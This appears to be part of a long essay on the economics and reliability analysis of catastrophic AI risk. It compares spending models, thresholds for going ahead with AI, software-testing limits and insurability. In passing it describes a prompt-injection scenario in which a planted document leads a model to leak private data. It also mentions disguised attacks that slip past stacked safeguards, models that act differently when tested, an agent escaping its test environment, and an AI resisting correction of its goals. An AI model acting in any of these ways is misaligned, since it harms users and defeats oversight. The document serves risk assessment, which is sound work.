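Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, treats extinction as a single gamble that humanity faces at the end of a period of about ten years. Until then, people divide their income between consumption and safeguards. If the gamble goes well they enjoy the rest of their lives, and if it goes badly they lose them. They are spending the right amount when one more dollar taken from consumption costs them as much as the resulting cut in risk is worth. If s is the share of income that goes to safeguards, this condition becomes

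s/(1 − s) = effectiveness × risk × value of life

Effectiveness is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%. The risk is the chance of extinction at the current level of spending. The value of life is what an average person's remaining years are worth, as a multiple of one year's consumption. Jones first tries deliberately cautious numbers: 0.01 for effectiveness, 1% for the risk, and 180 for the value of life, which is $10 million divided by yearly consumption of $56,000. Their product is 1.8%, so he suggests that spending at least that share of gross domestic product (GDP) could be optimal.

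Effectiveness and risk both change as spending rises, so the full model needs a formula for the risk. In the notation of the earlier sections, it is

P(x) = A + B·exp(−x/k)

Here A is the irreducible risk, B is the risk that safeguards can remove, and x is the spending. In the baseline, A and B are both 0.5%, and spending a year's GDP would remove half of B. Jones also lowers the value of a life from $10 million to $7.5 million, since people will have ten fewer years to lose when the danger arrives. The optimal spending is 15.8% of GDP a year for ten years, which removes two thirds of B and leaves a total risk of 0.67%.

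| Change from Jones's baseline | Best spending, share of GDP per year | Risk that remains |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15.8% | 0.67% |
| Starting risk is 0.5%, not 1% | 8.3% | 0.39% |
| Starting risk is 2% | 23.2% | 1.20% |
| Safeguards can remove a fifth of the risk, not half | 5.9% | 0.93% |
| A year's GDP removes a fifth of B, not half | 7.2% | 0.93% |
| A year's GDP removes four fifths of B | 12.5% | 0.57% |
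| Future people count as much as one extra generation | 29.5% | 0.56% |

Jones then drew the uncertain inputs at random ten million times, with the starting risk between 0% and 2%. Optimal spending averaged 8.1% of GDP. It was at least 1% in 65% of the draws and zero in 33.1%. Spending nothing is best when the risk is small and safeguards do little to reduce it, because even the first dollar then buys less than a dollar's worth of safety.

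### The same optimum in structural terms

Jones's solution rearranges into a form close to P* = k·r/H. The risk that remains at the optimum is

P* = A + k/H

where H is the value of a life in money. The irreducible part A is an extra term, and the rate r drops out because the danger comes once, so there is no yearly stream of losses to discount. H also depends on the spending itself. People who give up 15.8% of their consumption value each remaining dollar more, which in Jones's model lowers the money value of a life by 29%.

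The percentages in the table, which come from the conference version of March 2025, fail a check in dollars. Spending 15.8% of GDP for ten years costs each American about $134,000. It lowers the chance of extinction by a third of a percentage point, which is worth about $33,000 per person at $10 million a life. The cause appears to be a mismatch of units. The model treats the ten years as one period with an income of 1, so ten years of spending at 15.8% count as a cost of 0.158. But it measures the value of life in years of consumption, and 180 years are only 18 ten-year periods. Solving Jones's equation with the mixed units reproduces his 15.8%. Solving it in years throughout gives an optimum of zero, because spending a year's GDP would achieve half of a safety improvement that is worth only 60% of a year's GDP.

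In structural terms, k is about 1.4 years of GDP and H is about 120 years of consumption, so k/H is 1.2%. The removable risk is only 0.5%, already below that, as with a building whose cheapest design is safer than the optimum. The rough figure also falls, from 1.8% of GDP a year to 1.8% of a single year's GDP, or 0.18% a year for ten years.

Large spending can still be right with different inputs. With consistent units, optimal spending is 15.8% a year when the starting risk is 10% and safeguards can remove half of it. Jones cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers whose median estimate of existential risk was 5% or 10%, depending on the wording of the question. At a starting risk of 5%, optimal spending is 8.3% a year.

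Jones's baseline is also very pessimistic about safeguards. It assumes that halving the removable risk would cost a year of American GDP, about $28 trillion, which seems implausibly high. If 1% of that amount were enough, the best total spending would be about 5% of one year's GDP, or 0.5% a year for ten years, and the removable risk would fall from 0.5% to about 0.01%. That budget is small compared with those in Jones's table, but far larger than what any developer now spends on safeguards.

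### The case from ordinary government practice

Shulman and Thornley reach a similar conclusion by a simpler method in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* They consider the risk that nuclear war, engineered pandemics or AI will cause a global catastrophe, which they define as an event that kills at least 5 billion people. They propose a ten-year American programme costing less than $400 billion that includes vaccine research, monitoring of waterways for new pathogens, arms control and AI safety research. They assume that it would lower the chance of a global catastrophe in the decade by at least 0.1 percentage points.

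Since a catastrophe would kill at least five ninths of the world's population, the programme would save about 181,500 American lives on average. At $7 million each, the lowest value that the US Department of Transportation uses, they are worth $1.27 trillion. Shulman and Thornley then put all the costs at the start and all the benefits at the end, and discount at 7% a year, the highest rate in American regulatory guidance, which still leaves a benefit of $646 billion. With the Department's central value of $11.8 million, a 3% discount rate and a risk reduction of 0.5 percentage points, which they consider more realistic, the benefit is about $8 trillion, or twenty times the cost.

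The weak point is the assumption that the programme would reduce the risk of catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points. The argument for this figure is that, in a large set of imagined worlds that fit the present evidence, the programme would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in a thousand. This is a judgment with no data behind it, though the figure has some room for error because the programme breaks even at about 0.06 points.

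The AI part of the programme passes the cost-benefit test by a much wider margin. Shulman and Thornley allot it at most $10 billion. By their most cautious valuation, the benefits cover that cost if the spending lowers the chance of a global catastrophe by about 1 in 65,000 over the decade. Even if the risk from AI over that period is only 1 in 1,000, the research would need to remove just one sixty-fifth of it.

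They also expect steeply diminishing returns, for a reason that fits the exponential formula. Suppose one measure halves the chance that an engineered pathogen spreads, and another halves the chance that a spreading pathogen causes a catastrophe. If the combined risk starts at 1%, either measure alone removes half a percentage point, but adding the second removes only another quarter of a point. When the effects of safeguards multiply in this way, the most effective ones pass an ordinary cost-benefit test, and going beyond them reduces the risk only a little.

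### Whether to proceed at all

Neither calculation includes the benefits of AI. Jones assumes that AI will arrive and asks only how to limit the damage. Jones's earlier model, in *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), weighs the benefits against the harm.

In the simple version of the model, society chooses how many years to run an AI. Each year permanently raises consumption by 10% and carries a 1% chance of human extinction. The gain equals the expected loss when a year of life is worth ten times a year's consumption. In the United States today, a year of life is worth about six times a year's consumption, so society should run the AI until rising wealth brings that multiple to ten.

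How soon this happens depends on η, the coefficient of risk aversion from Weitzman's model. If η is 1 (log utility, where every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of well-being), the multiple rises so slowly that society stops only after 40 years, when consumption has grown 55-fold and the accumulated chance of extinction is 33%. If η is 2, society stops after 4.5 years, with an accumulated risk of 4%. If η is 3, it stops after 2.4 years, with a risk of 2%. If the yearly risk is 2% instead of 1%, the balance point is a multiple of five, which Americans have already passed, so the best choice is never to start.

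In the richer version, society either accepts or declines a one-time risk. AI would raise growth from 2% to 10% a year, and perhaps halve the death rate as well. Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, ask almost the same question about AI that could do all economically valuable work better than people. Their planner compares growth of 1.75% a year without such AI to 30% with it, and discounts future benefits by 3% a year. The table gives the highest one-time chance of extinction that is acceptable in each model.

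| Risk aversion η | Jones, 10% growth | Jones, 10% growth and half the death rate | Jones, infinite consumption at once | Growiec and Prettner, 30% growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (1.01 in Jones) | 35% | 57% | 93% | 45% |
| 1.5 | | | | 0.28% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 0.001% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | |

Growiec and Prettner treat η = 1.5 as the realistic case, so their main answer is 0.28%. If extinction is certain, their planner proceeds only if it is at least 196 years away. If the yearly risk keeps growing with consumption, the planner never proceeds.

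The column for infinite consumption shows why risk aversion matters. When η is above 1, well-being has a ceiling, however much people consume. With η at 2, an average American already enjoys six sevenths of the maximum, so AI can add at most one seventh. Ordinary growth of 2% a year would deliver about half of that gain anyway, in present value. AI would therefore add only one fourteenth of maximum well-being, which does not justify a risk of extinction above 7.1%.

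The ceiling on well-being per year doesn't limit the gains from longer lives, because those gains come from extra years. In Jones's model, halving the death rate from 1% to 0.5% a year raises the average lifespan from 100 to 200 years. This makes the present value of a life a third larger, which on its own justifies accepting a 25% risk of extinction. If AI would speed up medicine only modestly, the cut-off should be much closer to the one without longer lives.

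### Why the cut-offs differ so widely

With the same risk aversion (η = 2), Jones accepts a 7.1% risk of extinction for infinite consumption, while Growiec and Prettner accept 0.001% for growth of 30%. Most of this gap comes from the value of a year of life in each model. Jones sets it at six times yearly consumption, which matches what American regulators use. Growiec and Prettner set a level of consumption at which life is worth nothing, and their risk thresholds at η = 1, 1.5 and 2 all fit today's consumption being about 47,000 times that level.

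That is an extreme starting point. If average consumption is $47,000 a year, it implies that life at one dollar a year has no value and that nearly all the possible gain in well-being comes between that level and today's. At η = 1.5, a year of life is then worth about 430 years of consumption, or $20 million, compared with the roughly $250,000 that regulators use. If a year of life is instead worth six times annual consumption and everything else is unchanged, the threshold rises from 0.28% to about 16%.

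So ordinary valuation does not imply 0.28%. The 16% figure is no more reliable, because it would drop sharply with a higher η or slower growth. At η = 2 and 10% growth, Jones's cut-off is only 4.9%.

In Jones's baseline, unlimited spending on safeguards still leaves a 0.5% chance of extinction. That is below every cut-off in his earlier model but above Growiec and Prettner's cut-off of 0.28%, so two planners could agree on every detail of the safeguards and still disagree on whether to build AI. A developer that has reached its cost-optimal level of safety has therefore not shown that it should go ahead.

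### Extinction happens only once

The structural method assumes that someone rebuilds after each failure, but nobody rebuilds after extinction. If the danger is a constant yearly probability P, the present value of the losses changes from H·P/r to H·P/(r + P), because the losses stop once the catastrophe has happened. At an r of 5% and a P of 1 in 10,000, this lowers the present value by only 0.2%. The larger change is in H, which has to include everything people would otherwise have gone on to enjoy, as in Rackwitz's case of a structure that its owner abandons. Jones's value of life already includes this.

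The formula makes a single yes-or-no comparison, so it leaves out the chance to learn before deciding. A planner who expects to know more in ten years has a reason to wait. When Dutch engineers found that some river dikes were weaker than their design level suggested, they could still strengthen them. But Growiec and Prettner stress that an AI that has taken control would not let people correct its goals, so people would have to get those goals right at the first attempt.

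Jones grants that it may be best to delay until further work can no longer lower the risk, and says his cut-offs apply from then on. He also cites the economists Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman, who show that slower adoption of a powerful technology can be optimal when the damage is hard to reverse. The online post *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’: An Extension for EAs* extends his model. Under a correction added in August 2025, a pause is optimal for some input values.

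### A price that comes from small risks

Estimates of the value of a statistical life come from choices such as taking a hazardous job for extra pay. Shulman and Thornley note that the risks in these choices are often around 1 in 10,000. A person who would pay $1,000 to remove a risk of that size has a value of statistical life of $10 million. At that rate, the person would pay $1 million to remove a 10% risk, which is more than most people have.

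Multiplying a large risk by the value of a statistical life overstates how much to spend on safeguards, because people can't pay more than their wealth to escape the risk. It understates the compensation they would demand for accepting the risk, which has no such limit. At η = 2, Jones's model implies that no amount of consumption makes up for a one-time risk above 7.1%, whereas multiplication would price a 7.1% risk at $710,000 per person. A planner who multiplies will therefore be too willing to proceed.

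Shulman and Thornley's estimate largely avoids this problem. Their programme lowers each American's chance of dying by about 5 in 10,000 over ten years, which is close to the risks that economists have studied. Growiec and Prettner's estimate goes furthest beyond those risks. Under log utility, the planner in their model would give up 87.5% of consumption every year, for ever, to remove a 10% chance of immediate extinction. Like Weitzman's 83%, this is only an upper limit on what to spend.

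### People not yet born

The baseline of Jones's 2025 spending model gives no weight to future generations. Including them increases the loss from extinction by the value of their lives. Jones adds one future generation the size of the present population and values each new life at twice the remaining life of a 40-year-old. This triples H and raises the optimum from 15.8% to 29.5%, subject to the same problem with units. With exponential returns, tripling H adds about 1.1k to a budget that is already above zero, so a planner who counts a thousand generations would still have a finite budget.

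Giving future people more weight has a less predictable effect on whether to proceed. Jones's earlier model already counts people born later but discounts their well-being. Lowering the discount rate gives them more weight, which cuts Jones's acceptable risk from 7.1% to 3.1% for infinite consumption at η = 2. If AI also halves the death rate, the same change raises the acceptable risk from 30% to 91%, because future people would also live longer. Jones gives the example of a steady population whose members come to live twice as long. Twice as many people are then alive at any time, and a planner who adds up well-being would accept a 50% chance of extinction to get there. Many people would reject that conclusion, and with it the practice of treating longer lives as compensation for a risk of extinction.

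Jones points to a related weakness in his model, which treats a 10% chance that everyone dies as equal to the certain death of 10% of the population because each person's risk is the same. Growiec and Prettner suggest that people may have evolved to be more averse to shared risks than to separate ones, because births can replace individuals who die separately but not a species that dies all at once. Such an aversion would lower the cut-offs in both models.

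Shulman and Thornley leave future generations out of their main calculation because they think voters would reject the resulting policy. They argue that if the loss of all future people is overwhelmingly bad, governments should impose extreme costs on the living for tiny cuts in risk. They would instead count future people only as far as citizens are willing to pay to protect them, which makes the policy democratic but makes the weight of future people depend on the generosity of those alive now. If each American gave $5 a year, that would raise $1.65 billion annually, which they think is enough to build large refuges where survivors could start again.

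### Who accepts the risk

People exposed to the risks of a frontier model haven't agreed to them the way a worker does by taking a dangerous job for higher pay, and most of them live outside the country that makes the decisions. Ordinary regulation also imposes risks without each person's consent, but those risks are small, and the people who lose from one rule often gain from another, whereas extinction would leave no winners to compensate anyone.

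People would also disagree about the gamble if asked. In Jones's simple model with η at 2, a person with half the average American consumption values a year of life at 2.5 times their own consumption, and would want to run the AI even at a yearly extinction risk of 2%. The average American values a year of life at six times their own consumption and would refuse that risk, so a single cut-off for the world would go against what one of them wants.

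Growiec and Prettner expect the actual decision to be made by a few political leaders and heads of AI companies, whose careers suggest an unusually high tolerance for risk and who may feel that rivals leave them no choice. In the table, that would move the decision from the η = 1.5 row towards the η = 1 row, where the acceptable risk is 45%.

### Probabilities that nobody has measured

All these results depend on a probability of extinction that comes from expert opinion. Growiec and Prettner collect estimates from below 0.01% to above 95% and decline to choose among them. The $10 billion for AI safety research in Shulman and Thornley's programme is worthwhile at almost any estimate in that range, provided the research removes a modest share of the risk. The decision to proceed depends much more on which estimate is used, because the expert estimates fall on both sides of every cut-off in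 the table.

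## Failure probabilities without failure statistics

The failure probabilities behind building codes are less firmly grounded than they appear beside expert estimates of the risk of extinction from AI. Engineers calculate them from what they know about loads and materials, because modern structures collapse too rarely, and differ too much from one another, for a count of collapses to support a figure such as 1 in 100,000 a year. JCSS agrees with its critics that the data for this calculation are often scarce, but replies that the older codes, which state no probability, have the same problem.

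### Where a structural failure probability comes from

Suppose the load on a beam and the strength of the beam each scatter by 10% around a typical value, and the typical strength is 1.8 times the typical load. If both are lognormal (their logarithms follow a bell curve), β is about 4.2, the JCSS target for the most common design situation. An engineer can calculate this β from steel samples and load records without seeing a beam of this design fail.

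The calculated failure probability depends on the far ends of the two curves, where there are almost no samples. Replacing the lognormal curves with normal ones gives a failure probability about three times as high from the same data. Engineers can accept this because they treat the result as a notional probability, useful for comparing designs, and can calibrate it against older rules whose structures have performed well. JCSS describes its targets as compatible with such calibration studies and with statistical observations.

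The calculation leaves out several causes of collapse. Vrouwenvelder (2014), in *Reliability based structural design*, lists terrorist attacks, vandalism and design errors among the hazards that engineers can foresee. He sets deliberate attacks aside because they are extremely difficult to model, since an attacker generally aims for a load higher than the structure can resist. Quality assurance deals with mistakes by designers and builders, but so far it has little connection to reliability analysis. For hazards that everyone has overlooked, engineers rely on robustness, which means designing a structure so that local damage from any cause does not lead to total collapse.

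A JCSS target of 1 in 100,000 a year therefore means 1 in 100,000 if supervision has prevented gross errors and nobody attacks.

### What structures have that AI models lack

Engineers can calculate how a structure will behave from strength tests of its concrete and steel and decades of wind records. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) explains why this method fails for modern AI. An analyst can model a power grid by combining the failure rates of its generators, lines and transformers, but a neural network does not divide into components with failure rates of their own.

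Engineers can also test a finished structure by putting a heavy load on it, which Vrouwenvelder calls the ultimate test. A bridge that has carried 500 tonnes will very probably carry 400 tomorrow. Refusals are weaker evidence about an AI model, because a model that has refused 500 dangerous requests may still comply with the next one if someone words it differently.

Next year's office block will closely resemble this year's, so experience with one helps to predict the other, but a new frontier model has abilities that nobody has seen in use. Many of the worst AI scenarios also involve people trying to cause harm, a hazard that structural calculations leave out.

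Van Dantzig's optimum of one flood in 125,000 years required extrapolating to 2,500 times the length of his tide records. This was defensible because what he was modeling was stable. The tides had followed a regular curve, and storms do not adapt to the height of a dike.

### How much testing can prove

Suppose a system runs for n years without failing, and each year carries the same independent failure probability p. The chance of this is (1 − p)^n. Setting it equal to 5% and solving for p gives about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 20 is about 3.0. A larger p would have produced at least one failure with a probability above 95%, so 3/n is the 95% upper bound on p.

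Supporting a target of 1 in a million a year therefore takes about 3 million years of service without a failure. A group of 300,000 similar buildings would accumulate that in ten years if none failed. If thirty frontier models each spent a year in service without a catastrophe, the upper bound on the yearly probability per model would be about 10%.

The software reliability researchers Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached a similar conclusion in 1993 by calculating what a period without failures implies about future reliability. In the simplest version, a tester starts by treating every failure rate as equally likely. After t years without a failure, the probability of surviving another s years is t/(t + s). A system that has run for ten years without a failure therefore has an even chance of lasting ten more. Reducing the chance of failure in the coming year to 1 in a million would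 take about a million years without a failure. A stronger claim than the record supports requires good reason, from before testing began, to expect high reliability. Littlewood concludes in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* that science can justify only fairly modest claims.

Butler and Finelli of NASA examined aircraft control in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. They used a requirement of at most one failure in a billion ten-hour missions, which corresponds to a mean time to failure of 10 billion hours. A tester needs to observe at least one failure to make any estimate, and the table gives the expected wait for it.

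| Copies on test | Expected time to the first failure |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1,141,550 years |
| 10 | 114,155 years |
| 100 | 11,415 years |
| 10,000 | 114 years |

Fixing bugs as they are found doesn't shorten testing enough. In one experiment that Butler and Finelli reanalysed, a program's chance of error per input fell from 98% after the first repair to 0.08% after the sixth. If that trend continued, the program would meet the aircraft requirement after 23 repairs, but finding the 23rd bug would take about 340,000 years. For the six programs in the experiment, the projected time to find the last bug ranged from 45,000 to 680,000 years.

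Redundancy gives much less protection when the redundant parts tend to fail together. Three teams can write separate versions of a program and let the majority decide. If each version errs once in a million runs, and the program runs once a second, independent errors would make the whole system fail about once in 100 million hours. If the errors coincide, the chance of failure could be as high as 1% an hour, a million times higher than with independent errors. When the researchers John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs, the versions failed together far more often than independence would predict.

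Testing also cannot establish whether versions of a very reliable system fail independently. If each version fails once in 100,000 hours and two fail together once in 10 million hours, a century of testing would probably show no joint failure. A tester who took this as proof of independence would estimate the system's failure rate at 3 in 10 billion per hour, when the true rate is about 1 in 10 million per hour.

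AI developers face this problem when they stack safeguards, for example by training a model to refuse, screening its inputs with a second model and monitoring accounts. If three layers each let through 1 in 100 attacks and fail independently, together they let through 1 in a million. If the same disguised attacks get past every layer, the combination lets through 1 in 100.

This pessimism has partial answers. Ashmore (2014) argues in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in all. A different approach pairs a complex program with a much simpler one that does only the critical computations and may contain no faults. If the complex program's failure is independent of the simple one's imperfection, the chance that the pair fails is at most the chance that the complex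 program fails multiplied by the chance that the simple one is imperfect. If both chances are 1 in 1,000, that limit is 1 in a million. The chance that the simple program is imperfect is a judgment about the quality of its design, so the method replaces some of the testing with an argument.

Butler and Finelli themselves calculate that testers can verify very high reliability in a system that rarely has to act and can be tested quickly. Some AI safeguards seem to fit this description. Suppose attackers make 1,000 serious attempts a year and the target is one success in a million years. Each attempt must then have less than a one-in-a-billion chance of success, and showing this takes 3 billion trials without a failure. If each trial takes a tenth of a second, 1,000 copies of the safeguard would finish in three and a half days.

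The hard part is therefore getting 3 billion attacks that resemble those real attackers will use, and judging 3 billion answers reliably, rather than finding the computing power. Attackers notice what fails and change their methods, so a bound that holds for a fixed list of attacks may not hold for later ones. Testers also can't assume that the model behaves in the test as it will in use. According to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026), testers may give a model less computing time, fewer attempts and weaker tools than it will have in use, and more capable models may undermine the accuracy of the tests. Engineers don't have this last problem with concrete, since a sample doesn't behave differently because it is being tested.

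### The chance that the argument is wrong

When testing cannot reach a target, developers have to rely on argument. In AI, this often takes the form of a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe to use in a particular setting. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, show that such an argument can support only a limited degree of confidence, however small the probability it arrives at. The calculated probability applies only if the argument is sound. If X is the catastrophe and A is the event that the argument is sound, then

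P(X) = P(X | A)·P(A) + P(X | not A)·P(not A)

Their example is a report that puts the chance of catastrophe at 1 in a billion. Suppose there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the report contains a serious flaw, and a 1 in 1,000 chance of catastrophe if it does. The chance that the report is flawed and a catastrophe happens is then 1 in a million, a thousand times the report's figure. The table shows the results for other claims under the same two assumptions.

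| Claimed probability | Probability after allowing for a flaw |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 9,900 |
| 1 in a million | 1 in 500,000 |
| 1 in a billion | 1 in a million |
| 1 in a trillion | 1 in a million |

The correction hardly matters for the looser targets in the JCSS table, but it is far larger than the cost-optimal target of 1 in 800 billion a year for a failure that kills everyone. To support that figure, an argument would need, for example, both the chance of a flaw and the chance of catastrophe given a flaw to be below about 1 in a million.

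A guess of 1 in 1,000 for the chance of a flaw may be low. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the top ones. The true share of flawed papers should be higher, since many flaws never come to light. They distinguish flaws in the theory, in the model built on it, and in the calculations. The 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test had a flaw in its model. Its designers had a sound theory but left out the reactions of one lithium isotope. They expected a yield of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15, and the fallout killed a Japanese fisherman.

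Their best-documented case concerns the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider, a particle accelerator in New York. Some people feared that it might create a form of matter that would consume the Earth. Physicists replied that cosmic rays constantly cause similar collisions and that stars survive them. They estimated the risk at less than 2 in a billion a year. Their reasoning took about 30 steps. If each step had even a 1 in 10,000 chance of error, the chance of a flaw would be about 0.3%, more than a million times the calculated risk.

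The argument was flawed because nobody would be alive to observe a planet that had been destroyed, so the Earth's survival is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed this out after the collider had been running for five years. Their corrected bound was below 1 in a trillion a year, lower than the original. The episode shows that experts can miss serious errors in important safety arguments, and that a flawed argument can have a true conclusion.

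The probability of catastrophe given a flaw matters as much as the probability of a flaw, and Ord and colleagues admit that the first is the hardest term to estimate. It may be tiny for particle colliders, because no established physics predicts a disaster. It is probably much larger for a frontier model that could help someone build a weapon, because some people want such help and will look for the flaw. If it is 1 in 10, a 1 in 1,000 chance of a flaw produces a 1 in 10,000 risk of catastrophe.

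If a report's claimed probability of 1 in a billion rests on a flawed argument, the true risk is probably higher, because almost any other value is higher. With a moderate probability, the true risk could just as easily be lower. Ord and colleagues also address the possibility that their own argument is flawed. Even if there is a 90% chance that readers should take the report's figure at face value, the remaining 10% raises the estimate from 1 in a billion to about 1 in 10 million.

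The best protection against a mistake in a safety argument is a second, independent argument. The safety analysis for the Large Hadron Collider at CERN, the European physics laboratory, gives three reasons not to fear that it will create a dangerous black hole, so all three would have to fail for there to be any danger. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that Michelangelo Mangano, one of the analysis's two authors, has spoken of a probability below 1 in 10^40. Even three good arguments can't justify a number that low, because a one in a trillion chance that all three share a mistake would be vastly larger.

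Structural engineers face the same problem, since their targets also assume that nobody has made a gross error. They can still use the cost optimum to choose the thickness of a beam, because the risk from gross errors is roughly the same for a thick beam and a thin one. That risk adds a constant to the total cost and leaves the best thickness unchanged. But whether to build at all depends on the full probability of failure, and for AI, flawed arguments may account for most of that probability.

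Spending on independent checks can reduce this part of the risk, unlike irreducible risk. Suppose failure costs $1 trillion a year and the chance of catastrophe is 1 in 10 if the safety argument is flawed. An independent review that lowers the chance of an undetected flaw from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 is then worth $90 million a year. Once the calculated risk is well below the risk from flaws, spending on independent checks does more good than adding another layer of the same safeguard.

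### Should greater uncertainty mean a looser target?

A JCSS rule relaxes the reliability target when loads and strengths vary widely, as they do in earthquakes. Applying this rule to AI would mean requiring the least safety from the systems that people understand worst.

The rule holds because safety costs more when scatter is higher. With lognormal curves, cutting the failure probability tenfold takes about 7% more strength if load and strength each scatter by 10%, 23% more if they scatter by 30%, and 40% more if they scatter by 50%. Higher scatter therefore raises k and, since P* = k·r/H, loosens the target. This makes sense for earthquakes, because no affordable research will make the ground shaking predictable before the building goes up. The owner can only buy more strength, and at some point the money does more good elsewhere.

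Most of the uncertainty about AI comes from ignorance, which testing and research can reduce. If regulators copied the JCSS rule, a developer that skipped its tests would get a looser target because it would be more uncertain about its model.

Uncertainty about the size of the loss has the opposite effect and makes the optimal target stricter. In the earlier example, where the loss was anywhere between $1 billion and $10 quadrillion, the average was more than 400 times the middle of the range. If uncertainty makes each cut in risk ten times as expensive but multiplies the average loss by 400, the optimal target becomes 40 times stricter. The JCSS shortcut leaves out this effect because it is based on a known failure cost for a building.

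The problem is therefore the shortcut, not the cost optimum. If safety is very expensive and research cannot make it cheaper, the formula does give a looser target, but the developer should then ask whether the model is worth its remaining risk. JCSS also notes that quality assurance and inspection usually reduce uncertainty and so make a higher reliability class more attractive. That advice applies well to AI. According to Ziosi and colleagues, the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI similarly requires developers to add a safety margin for uncertainty about the model, the assessment and the safeguards.

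### Current estimates of AI risk

Because they lack failure statistics, researchers have begun to borrow from probabilistic risk assessment, which nuclear engineers use to find the sequences of events that could damage a reactor core. The analyst breaks an accident into steps, estimates the probability of each step given the ones before, and multiplies these probabilities.

Wisakanto and colleagues adapt the method to AI. Assessors list a model's abilities, its knowledge and the tools it can use, and trace how each might lead to harm. They also work backwards from possible harms to their causes. In one example, an attacker plants a document containing hidden instructions in a collection that the model consults. When the model retrieves the document, the instructions lead it to send private data to an outsider. Assessors estimate the likelihood and severity of such a sequence in broad bands,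 such as orders of magnitude, because nobody knows enough to justify a precise figure.

Other researchers build scenario models of particular attacks. Ziosi and colleagues describe a method that splits a representative scenario, such as a criminal group using ransomware against small firms, into steps. Analysts estimate how likely each step is without AI, then use an AI model's scores on related tests to estimate how much the AI helps. They combine the results statistically, and have done this for nine models of cyber risk. However, there is little guidance on turning test scores, which measure what an AI model can do, into the probability of a crime.

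The uncertainty in such a chain grows quickly. Suppose a chain has five steps and each estimate could be wrong by a factor of ten in either direction. If the errors are independent, the product could be wrong by a factor of about 170 either way. If all the errors are in the same direction, for example because every expert underestimates how resourceful attackers are, the product could be wrong by a factor of 100,000.

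Underestimating the failure probability costs far more than overestimating it, as with the size of the loss, at least if returns to safety spending are exponential. A developer with a wide range of estimates should therefore plan for a probability well above the middle of that range.

When analysts lack failure data, they ask experts to estimate probabilities. Wisakanto and colleagues use a version of the Delphi technique, in which assessors make separate estimates, compare their reasons and revise. This exposes mistakes and hidden assumptions, but can also narrow the range of estimates without adding evidence. Ziosi and colleagues say that the limits of expert elicitation for frontier AI have not been studied enough, and that the risk of loss of control is especially hard to estimate because no relevant historical data exist.

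*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) replies that none of this makes AI unusual. The engineers who warned against launching the space shuttle Challenger in 1986 had no large statistical trials either, and risk managers often have to work with contested expert judgments because doing nothing is also a choice. This is a good argument against ignoring AI risk until someone can measure it. It gives less support to cost-optimal targets, because people can decide to delay a launch without knowing whether the chance of disaster is 1% or 10%, but a target of 1 in a million is useful only if they can tell whether a system meets it.

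### What the incidents of 2026 can add

Estimating how often failures occur requires a count of failures and a count of the occasions on which a failure could have happened. Neither count is reliable for the AI incidents of 2026. Ziosi and colleagues (2026) describe public collections such as the AI Incident Database as voluntary and hard to combine, and developers release little information about how people use their models. A rise in reported incidents could therefore reflect more failures, more use or better reporting. Insurers need the same counts to set a price.

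Better records would help most with minor failures. If a complete register listed three incidents of one kind in a year, the true rate would probably lie between 0.6 and 9 a year. That range is much narrower than those experts give for catastrophes, but it applies only to that kind of incident and to the models then in use. There is no established curve, like van Dantzig's for high tides, for extrapolating from small AI incidents to events with thousands of deaths. Incidents may also not be independent, since a thousand copies of a model making the same mistake on the same day is closer to one failure than to a thousand.

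A single incident can be strong evidence against a safety case. Ord and colleagues recommend checking whether a risk estimate also predicts the right number of smaller, more common accidents. Suppose a developer calculates that an AI agent has a 1 in 1,000 chance a year of breaking out of its test environment. Reviewers think there is a 10% chance that the calculation is flawed, in which case the true figure would be 30%. If an agent then breaks out within the year, the chance that the calculation is flawed rises from 10% to 97%. Any claim about catastrophes that relies on the same reasoning also loses its support, even though nobody has observed a catastrophe.

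## Harms that insurers will not cover

An insurer bases its premium on how often it expects a loss to happen and how large it expects the loss to be. The premium is therefore an outside estimate of H·P, the expected yearly loss in the cost-optimal formula, and the insurer loses money if that estimate is too low.

A fair premium equals H·P, and insurers add something for their costs, capital and uncertainty. For the earlier hypothetical building, whose collapse costs five times as much as its construction, the fair premium is 0.5% of the construction cost a year at a failure probability of 1 in 1,000, and 0.05% at 1 in 10,000. With r at 5%, the reduction in premiums is worth 9% of the construction cost and the extra strength costs 2.3%, so the owner pays for the strength. An insured owner faces the same total, x + H·P/r, that a code writer minimises, and the premiums build up a fund that compensates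 victims.

This requires the owner to be liable for the whole loss, the policy to cover it, and the premium to fall when the owner makes the building safer. Insurers have often gone further and set safety standards themselves. American car insurers pay for the crash-test ratings that have shaped vehicle design, and building owners follow fire codes largely because they could not otherwise get fire insurance, according to *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (Allen, 2026), a paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies.

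### What makes a loss insurable

In 1982 Baruch Berliner, an actuary at the reinsurer Swiss Re, published criteria for judging whether private insurers can cover a risk. Allen counts nine, and *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (2026) condenses them to six. Four conditions matter most for catastrophic harm.

1. Insurers can calculate how often the loss happens.
2. The largest possible loss has a limit that insurers can afford.
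3. Claims are mostly independent. An insurer with 10,000 independent policies, each with a 1 in 100 chance of a claim, can expect about 100 claims a year and will rarely see more than 130. If all the policies fail together, it pays nothing in most years and 10,000 claims at once in the others.
4. Moral hazard, the tendency to take less care once insured, is limited. For this, the insurer has to be able to see how careful its customer is.

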